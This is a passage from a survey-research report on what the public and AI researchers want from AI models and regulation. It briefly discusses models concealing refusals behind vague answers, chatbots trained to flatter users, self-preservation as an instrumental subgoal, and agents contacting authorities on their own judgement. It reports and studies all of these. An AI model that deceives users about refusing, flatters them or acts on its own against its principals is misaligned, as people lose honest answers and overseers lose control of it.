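People may also have liked the vague answer because they didn't notice that it was a refusal. They rated it far closer to full compliance than to a flat refusal. They also found it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason, although it is the only one of the four refusals that hides what the model is doing. A user with a legitimate question could conclude that there was nothing more to know. This conflicts with what many people wanted in PRISM, which was a model that is open about the limits of its answers.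 Researchers could test how much the preference depends on concealment by telling some participants afterwards that the chatbot had been vague on purpose, then asking them to rate the answer again.

### An answer that both sides accept

A model that refused to answer political questions would avoid taking sides, but it would probably please nobody. In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have since adjusted their models using their own tests of neutrality. Neutrality has no agreed definition. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that researchers can test by asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer.

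The study used 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The ten questions on each issue came from posts on Reddit, a discussion website, and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs.

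Each of the 7,434 US participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Scores measure agreement with "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
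| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |

To identify the neutral answer, Stray and colleagues first rule out any answer if another is more popular with one side and at least as popular with the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap in popularity between the two sides. In these averages, the gap for Grok's usual answer is as small as for the balanced one, but Grok's answer is ruled out because both sides liked the balanced answer more. When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20.

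People slightly preferred answers that argued for their own side to balanced ones. On average, each side's approval fell by about 8% when the answer was balanced, from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant complained that on school vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin".

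These results are encouraging for companies that want one model to serve everyone, but approval was lukewarm. On a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", the balanced answer scored slightly below 0.75 on both sides. People also rated only one answer per issue and never chose between a balanced answer and a flattering one. Balance might be a greater disadvantage when users can switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

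The definition suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts, which Stray and colleagues leave for later work. If many people on one side believed something false, the answer that each side approved of most equally might be one that left the false belief uncorrected.

### Stated wishes and actual choices

People in the neutrality study rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, with agreement that the answer was fair differing by 2% or less on average. Many people who ask for an unbiased model may therefore be content with one that shares their bias. A company that relied on users to report unfairness would hear mostly from those who disagreed with the model.

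Companies learn from users' choices mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. It then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose answers for their confident tone, the chatbot learns to sound confident, even if those people would say they wanted something else.

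Of the qualities people want in AI models, truthfulness is the most at risk, because people can't reward it when they can't tell whether an answer is true. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 of PRISM participants' conversations with AI models. Twelve of the answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors.

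Two cases are weak evidence, and they don't show that these users cared little about truth. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes to check each claim, far longer than people would spend while chatting. A better test would tell people which claims were false before they chose, though some might not accept the correction. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda.

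Flattery is different because users can see it and may enjoy it. PRISM-X, a later study, found that users reward it. Some of the qualities people want in a model also conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate, so people who asked for a friendly and truthful model may have to accept less of each quality.

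People's choices are less convincing evidence of what they want from AI models than economists' usual reasoning suggests, which often favours choices over statements because people can say something without having to act on it. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's praise without wanting a chatbot that praises everyone, just as a patient can want an honest doctor and still feel hurt by the truth. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI, the second most common fear after job losses. People with that fear might well choose answers that save them from thinking and later regret the habit.

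Reward models, which score answers, do not always reproduce users' choices. Zheng and colleagues tested six, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. These models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any type of refusal, although participants in the experiment had liked it best. If partial compliance is as misleading as it appears, the low scores may be more appropriate than the participants' preference for it.

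### From single answers to rules

Even a well-informed choice between two answers may be a poor guide to what rule a model should follow. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a leaflet urging young mothers in her town to vote for a candidate. She will naturally prefer an answer that provides the leaflet to a refusal. But a rule that allows the leaflet would also let a campaign send a million voters a different message each, which she wasn't considering when she chose. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its exercise, because people ranked answers to one prompt at a time and didn't weigh principles against each other. It also cites this limit as a reason for not simply adopting the public's preferences on political content.

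This is a good argument for not turning rankings directly into rules, but it also gives a company a reason to ignore any result it dislikes. The argument would be more persuasive if OpenAI had explained the risk of mass targeting to the same participants and found that they changed their views.

A choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. If someone prefers the shorter of two answers about vaccines, a company can't tell whether she wanted brevity, disliked a warning in the longer answer or thought one of the longer answer's claims was wrong. Each reason would suggest a different rule for the model.

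Hitzig and colleagues tried to learn the reasons from the people who took part in OpenAI's exercise. For each prompt, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After removing unclear entries, the researchers had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Many of the criteria contradicted each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for leaving out religious commentary, while another called for explaining the Islamic context.

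The researchers then turned the criteria into a score and tested whether it predicted people's preferences among new answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. People disagreed with one another, so no single score could have matched everyone. All three answers to each prompt were also versions of the same popular one, which probably made them hard to tell apart. Still, following the crowd's criteria will often produce an answer that a particular person likes less.

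Asking people directly about principles, as Anthropic did, avoids guessing the rule behind their choices. Deliberative polls on chatbots also brief people on each proposal first. But principles can be too vague to guide a model, since a word like "truthful" can mean different things. It would help to combine questions about principles with rankings of answers. A company could ask people to rank some answers, show them the rule their rankings imply and how it would apply in ten other cases, and then ask whether they still want that rule. OpenAI accepts that it would need a follow-up of this kind to check whether it had understood people.

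Ratings of text are an even weaker guide to how a model should act on its own. In the PRISM replies, 82 people asked for an obedient model, but only 12 mentioned independence in choosing goals, and eight of those rejected it. The question was about a language model, and few respondents are likely to have pictured one that sends emails or moves money.

People's views on whether AI models should report wrongdoing are even harder to measure. An AI agent that finds signs of fraud while doing a firm's accounts could tell the person who gave it the work, refuse to continue or contact the authorities. People who want it to report a large fraud may not want it to report a small tax error, or to act on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, so their reaction to one case would be weak evidence of the rule they would accept. A conjoint experiment could vary the seriousness of the offence, the strength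 of the evidence and whom the model tells, and estimate how much each affects people's judgements.

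## How AI researchers judge restrictions

Governments often ask AI researchers how to regulate AI. Researchers are much more hopeful about the technology than the public is, but many of them also want stricter rules. On some questions, such as which data companies may use to train their models, they are about as strict as the public. The two groups disagree more about bans and about regulating kinds of AI that may not exist yet.

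### More hopeful, but still in favour of rules

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mostly through AI conferences. In the results, published in 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In 2021, Georgia Tech students also liked AI much more than the public did but wanted about as much government regulation.

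*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in June and July 2024. The survey included some questions from British polls so that the answers could be compared.

| Answer | AI researchers | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
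| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

Among people who gave an opinion about training data, about 49% of both the public and university researchers wanted explicit permission, as did 45% of researchers in industry. Researchers look stricter than the public when "don't know" answers are included only because a quarter of the public gave that answer, compared with 5% of researchers.

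The researchers and the public also largely agreed about AI's risks. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three most likely harms. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British. However, researchers in the UK gave much the same answers as those elsewhere.

In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% of AI scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Someone with that view has good reason to want AI developed under rules.

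Researchers were divided on how fast AI should develop. In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In the American poll that year with a similar middle option, 33% of the public wanted to slow down. Researchers seem far less cautious than the public only when compared with a poll that had no middle option, in which 72% wanted to slow down.

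### AI that might have feelings

The clearest disagreement about regulation comes from a survey about AI with subjective experience, meaning the ability to experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults what governments and developers should do about such AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

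People rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For the statement that governments should pass regulation now, the public's average was 0.81 and the researchers' was −0.09. The researchers' average was close to zero because they were split, with 41% agreeing, 40% disagreeing and only 15% choosing the middle option.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public agreeing | Researchers agreeing |
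|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate it only once it exists or soon will | 40% | 38% |
| Governments should never regulate it | 13% | 11% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 15% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% | 68% |

Researchers seem to disagree mainly about when to regulate AI. 41% wanted regulation now and 38% wanted it later, a total of 79%, which is close to the 78% who rejected never regulating. The match is partly luck, since each person saw a random seven of fourteen statements, but it suggests that few researchers oppose regulation on principle.

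The shares of the public who wanted regulation now, later and never add up to 118%, so some people must have agreed with more than one of these options. Those answers could be consistent, because someone who thinks such AI is about to arrive might accept both "now" and "once it soon will exist". They could also reflect acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which would make the gap between the public and researchers look wider than it is.

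Researchers' greater hesitancy about restrictions is better explained by a difference in fear than by a belief that AI with subjective experience was further away. 59% of the public thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, compared with 46% of researchers. The two groups gave similar forecasts of when it would arrive, and both thought it unlikely that it existed already. Researchers were less inclined than the public to think it would never exist.

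The researchers were also mostly men (85%), while about half of the public sample were women, but this probably explains little of the gap between the two groups' views. If women favoured restrictions more than men by the same margin as in the AIMS survey, gender would account for roughly a seventh of the gap over regulating now.

### The effect of missing safeguards

Dreksler and colleagues also ran an experiment with both groups. Participants imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience. Some read nothing more, some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the AI less likely, and some read that it had no such safeguards. Participants then rated their support for the project from −2 to +2.

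| What people read about safeguards | Researchers' support | Public's support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| The company has them | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| The company has none | −0.60 | −0.70 |

Across both groups, support was about 1 point higher with safeguards than without them. But reading that safeguards existed made no clear difference compared with reading nothing about them. Many people probably assume that a company takes some precautions unless they learn otherwise.

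Researchers were more supportive of the project than the public when the text didn't mention safeguards. When it said there were none, only 22% of researchers and 21% of the public supported the project. So researchers' greater enthusiasm for AI seems to depend partly on trusting that someone is taking precautions.

The experiment measured support for a company's project, and someone can dislike a project without wanting the government to stop it. The safeguards protected the AI rather than people. Participants may have cared about the AI's suffering, or taken the lack of safeguards as a sign that the company was reckless.

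### Experts are sensitive to wording too

A question's wording can considerably change how the public answers it, and researchers are affected too, despite their expertise. The best-known example comes from forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys. Those forecasts are now dated and are weak evidence of what researchers expect today.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. AI Impacts asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2116. In 2022, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

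Researchers expect the full automation of jobs to come 69 years after machines can do every task better than people. This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

One explanation is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Tasks" may suggest narrow tests that computers keep passing, while "occupations" may suggest nurses, judges and priests. Researchers may also have thought that people would still want humans in some jobs, although they were told in the survey to consider what was feasible, not what society would adopt.

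The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers estimated when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Only the version about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption probably can't explain most of the 69-year gap, unless researchers thought a major disruption very likely. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by leaving out the questions about particular jobs for a random half of the group, and by giving everyone the same assumption about science.

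Wording also affected answers about extinction. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A disaster with a specific cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so naming the cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. But many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%.

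O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as able to predict the future and hides their uncertainty. They instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, the danger of AI causing an irreversible catastrophe.

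A survey of AI researchers concludes that they tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. But the answers to its open question don't show that the 97% who didn't mention extinction dismiss the danger. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how one sorts the replies. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these total at most 12%, since one reply could fall into several categories. That is a small minority, but about the same size as the group most worried about malicious use.

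Some changes in wording make little difference. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by certain years, and asked others by which year that likelihood would reach certain levels. The two groups' forecasts did not detectably differ.

### Do arguments change researchers' minds?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. About two-thirds were academic researchers, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety. Participants rated nine statements about advanced AI, read a short text and then rated the statements again.

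Each person surveyed received one of four texts at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about AI pursuing the wrong goals, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, and it didn't mention extinction.

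People became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. The warnings had much the same effect as the control article. Field suggests that some experts see AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that may escape control, and that they find it hard to revise these worldviews.

The experiment is too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If we compare only the answers people gave afterwards, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the 5-point scale for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect like the one found among the public. In May 2024, reading an article about AI's risks shifted Americans' beliefs by the equivalent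 of about 0.5 points on this scale. Researchers could be as easy to persuade as the public without this experiment detecting it.

Field also found that people who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and they were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

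Agreement with a general warning is also weak evidence of what researchers want done. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. They may think the risks deserve attention even though others exaggerate them.

### Researchers on automating their own work

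Interviews can reveal reasons that a scale from −2 to +2 leaves out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former employees of leading AI companies. They asked what might happen if AI took over developing better AI, which could speed up progress until people could no longer follow or control it.

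Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Many in both groups accepted that AI could improve itself, but they disagreed about how soon this would happen and what governments should do about it.

Participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Some worried that certain remedies would be worse than the problem. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

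Their expectations about secrecy may help explain this. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could speed up research, half thought companies would keep it to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy said that selling access would help competitors, or that companies could gain more by using their limited computing power for their own research. Those who expected a public release said companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If the most capable systems stay inside companies, outsiders can't judge whether a company has crossed a red line unless it has to disclose what it is doing.

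Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. This is a sensible way to collect arguments from people who have thought about the subject, but a poor way to estimate how common their opinions are, so the figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers share this fear.

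### A statement from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

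The statement is milder than some coverage suggested. It includes no call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". They want the world to be able to slow down if it ever has to. A person could sign the statement and still oppose every pause that pollsters have described to the public.

All 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day worked at companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. The software developer Willison later put the total at 1,324.

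These numbers don't measure what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign, or why. Those who didn't sign could include employees who thought it too weak, employees who thought it dangerous and employees who never heard of it. A survey would ask a random sample of staff, allow them to disagree and count those who didn't answer. The signatures do show that many people at fiercely competing companies were willing to support the same request, most of them under their own names.

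Some employees may have felt pressure to sign the letter, since their bosses had signed too. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore not defying the company.

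It is less clear whether a slowdown would help or hurt the companies. It could reduce their revenue, which makes their employees' support more convincing. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a slowdown that binds everyone would protect its position. Companies already in the lead might also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The signers may still have been sincere, and their request could be good even if it helped their employers.

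Surveys offer some evidence on whether employers influence researchers' views. Pew found that about 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with about 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But researchers in industry and universities didn't differ significantly in their answers about training data, where stricter rules could be expensive for AI companies. Any differences may have existed before the researchers took their jobs, since people who distrust AI companies are less likely to work for them.

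### Who counts as a researcher, and who replies

Part of the disagreement between these sources may come from whom they asked.

| Source | Who took part | Number | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online, including some social scientists | 4,260 | 4% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Authors at leading AI conferences and one journal | 582 | 6% |
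| Field | Mostly authors at one leading AI conference | 111 | about 10% |
| Field and colleagues | Researchers with an interest in automating AI research | 25 | 14% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees of AI companies, whatever their job | 1,324 | unknown |

Most respondents to the three surveys worked at universities, and many in Dreksler and colleagues' sample were still PhD students, so probably few were building the most advanced models. The interviews and the statement include more people who build them, but neither used a representative sample. It is therefore still unclear what the typical employee of a leading AI company thinks of a licence, a compulsory test or a pause.

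A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions affect whether they reply. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% of researchers wanted governments to regulate AI with subjective experience now. If people with that opinion were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among the invited researchers would be 26%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be 58%.

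Either way, the share would be below the public's 66%, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups. Dreksler and colleagues also reduced the risk of such bias by paying respondents the equivalent of $50 and leaving the exact topic out of the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, so their respondents may have been more interested in the social effects of AI than researchers usually are.

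## Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys of AI researchers and the public cover each person only once, so they can't show whether people would give the same answers a month later. Hardly anyone has asked the same people about AI regulation twice, so the best evidence comes from older political surveys and from studies of how people want AI models to decide and behave.

### A steady total with many changes

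Suppose a pollster asks the same 1,000 people in January and again in June whether they support a pause in AI development.

| | Support in June | Oppose in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in January | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Oppose in January | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Between January and June, 240 people, almost one in four, changed sides. Support is 60% in both months, so a newspaper would report that opinion hasn't moved. The correlation between the January and June answers is 0.5, where 1 means the January answers predict the June answers perfectly and 0 means they don't help at all. The flat national trends on several AI questions could hide just as much switching.

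Researchers can't separate real changes of mind from noise by interviewing people only twice. Two interviews give only one correlation, which depends both on how accurately the answers reflect people's attitudes and on how much those attitudes have changed.

### What a third interview adds

In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a method that separates noise from change with three interviews, or waves. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains the reasoning. Call the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2 r12, and so on. Noise weakens all three correlations by the same factor, however long the gap between interviews. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between waves 1 and 3 more than the other two:

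r12 = reliability × (stability from wave 1 to 2)

r23 = reliability × (stability from wave 2 to 3)

r13 = reliability × (stability from wave 1 to 2) × (stability from wave 2 to 3)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Stability is the correlation between people's true attitudes at two times. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels out both stabilities:

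reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23)

Suppose the pollster interviews the 1,000 people again in November. Support is still 60%, and another 240 people have changed sides since June. The table shows two possible results.

| | Noisy answers, steady attitudes | Exact answers, changing attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| r12 and r23 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
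| r13 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 |
| Stability from wave 1 to 3 | 0.2025 / 0.25 = 0.81 | 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25 |
| On a different side in November than in January | 264 people | 360 people |

When the switching is mostly noise, many people who gave an unusual answer in June return to their usual side by November, and the number on a different side than in January hardly grows. That number grows more when people really change their minds, because many of them keep their new view while others switch too.

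Valera gives a real example of a reliable test of something that changed. In the Philippines, 74 people took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, immediately after it and six months later. Heise's formula gives the test a reliability of 0.98, which means it measured knowledge almost perfectly. The first two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.59 because the course had changed what people knew, not because the test was poor.

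The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that answers are equally reliable in every wave, though a later version by Wiley and Wiley relaxes this. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is false if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Finally, it assumes that a person's next attitude depends only on her present one. If a news story frightens someone in June and she returns to her usual view by November, the formula would treat her June answer as noise even though it was accurate.

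*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations of this last assumption can badly bias the result, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when attitudes are unstable. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.13. If r13 came out at 0.12 instead of 0.25, the formula would give a reliability of about 2, which is impossible. In another of Valera's examples, with only 30 students, one estimate of stability did come out above 1.

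### Did the people or the questions fail?

Philip Converse based his theory of nonattitudes on interviews conducted in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that answers two years apart typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, and that answers four years apart were about as closely correlated. If the correlation between each pair of years were 0.4, Heise's formula would give a reliability of 0.4 and a stability of 1. That would mean people's attitudes had not changed in four years and 60% of the variation in their answers was noise.

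Converse also thought that real changes of opinion explained little of the inconsistency in people's answers, and attributed it to people who had no view and guessed. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer options would cause, and concluded that they explained nearly all of what Converse had found.

Heise's formula can't settle this dispute, because it measures the amount of noise but not its source. On a question where opinion is evenly split, Converse's account could mean that half of the people have a fixed view and the other half pick an answer at random in every interview. Achen's could mean that everyone has a fixed view, but the question is so vague that each person gives the matching answer only 85% of the time. In both cases, about 75% of people would give the same answer in any two interviews,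 and the formula would give a reliability of about 0.5 and a stability of 1. Ten interviews would reveal the difference, since about half of the people would never switch answers in Converse's case, compared with one in five in Achen's.

Other evidence supports both sides. Converse argued that the same team had written reliable questions on other subjects, and that candidates for Congress gave more coherent answers than the public did. Smith replies that the candidates answered somewhat different questions, and only once, so their answers might not have been stable either. But Smith also cites good evidence that some opinions are empty. In a study in Illinois, between 14% and 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion. Smith suspects that attitudes and nonattitudes are two ends of a continuum, which seems more plausible than either extreme view.

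Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, applied the three-wave method to 96 attitude questions in American panel surveys from 1956 to 1980. The average reliability was 0.58. It was about 0.5 when interviews were two years apart and 0.7 when they were two to four months apart, probably in part because people remembered their earlier answers better after the shorter gap. Questions about policy (0.54) were less reliable than questions about candidates (0.72).

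People with more schooling gave more reliable answers, as Converse would expect. Question design also seemed to matter. Seven-point scales with a verbal label on every point had a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for scales with labels only at the ends. The two kinds of scale often covered different topics, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

If questions about AI regulation are about as reliable as those older policy questions, many attitudes are more strongly related than the correlations between answers indicate. When two questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, a true correlation of 0.6 between the attitudes appears as 0.3. Guessing also moves lopsided results closer to an even split. If 40% of respondents choose at random between supporting and opposing a rule, and 80% of the others support it, the poll will show about 68% support.

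### Choosing between kidney patients

Some researchers want AI models to learn moral judgements from people, for example to help decide who should receive a donated kidney. They usually ask each person only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's judgements are steady enough for this.

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as the number of children who depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were usually about two days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the two patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who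 took part in three to five sessions.

For each repeated choice, Keswani and colleagues calculated:

response stability = times the person chose her more frequent answer ÷ times she saw the choice

If someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, their stability is 0.8, and they have departed from their usual answer 20% of the time. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

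These percentages are lower than the share of people who would change their answer in an ordinary survey with two interviews. A woman who chooses Patient A 80% of the time departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but she would give different answers in two interviews 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she chose Patient A 94% of the time, her two answers would differ 11% of the time. The formula also makes random answers look more consistent, because it treats whichever answer came up more often as the usual one. Someone who answered six to ten times by tossing a coin would depart from her "usual" answer only 34% to 38% of the time on average, not 50%.

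Accidental clicks probably don't explain most of the changes. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), asked 82 people to confirm each choice before it counted, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Over up to ten sessions, they still departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on cases that divided the participants, compared with 1% or less on cases where nearly everyone agreed.

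People can give inconsistent answers without being careless. In the larger study, people who seemed to base their choices on many of the facts changed their answers more often than people who relied on one or two. Some participants came to rely more on a single fact as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired. Keswani and colleagues can't tell which from the choices alone. An AI model should presumably learn from the later answers if people were working out their views, but not if they were tired.

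The inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict people. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent reasoning than for people who were stable in both.

The difference between easy and hard cases probably applies to AI policy too. Most people will probably repeat their answer when asked whether companies should test powerful models, because there are few reasons to oppose it. They may switch more often when choosing between safeguards and a ban. People also have less room to be inconsistent when a large majority agrees. If 80% support a rule in every wave, people can depart from their usual answer at most 20% of the time on average, whereas an even split sets almost no limit.

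These percentages can't be applied directly to questions about AI regulation. People answering the kidney question saw every relevant fact on the screen, and their sessions were only days apart. People asked about licensing AI models have to supply most of the facts themselves, and may see months of news between interviews. On the other hand, someone who distrusts all technology companies can answer the licensing question from a settled opinion, while nobody has a settled opinion about two imaginary patients. The 404 people were also only a third of the 1,227 who had passed the attention checks, and those who kept coming back were probably more conscientious than the rest.

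### The same wishes after 22 months

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stability over a longer period. In September 2025, it followed up with 530 of the 1,500 people who had described their ideal AI model for the original PRISM project about 22 months earlier. They read what they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences.

The answers agreed this closely even though the share of these people who used AI language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

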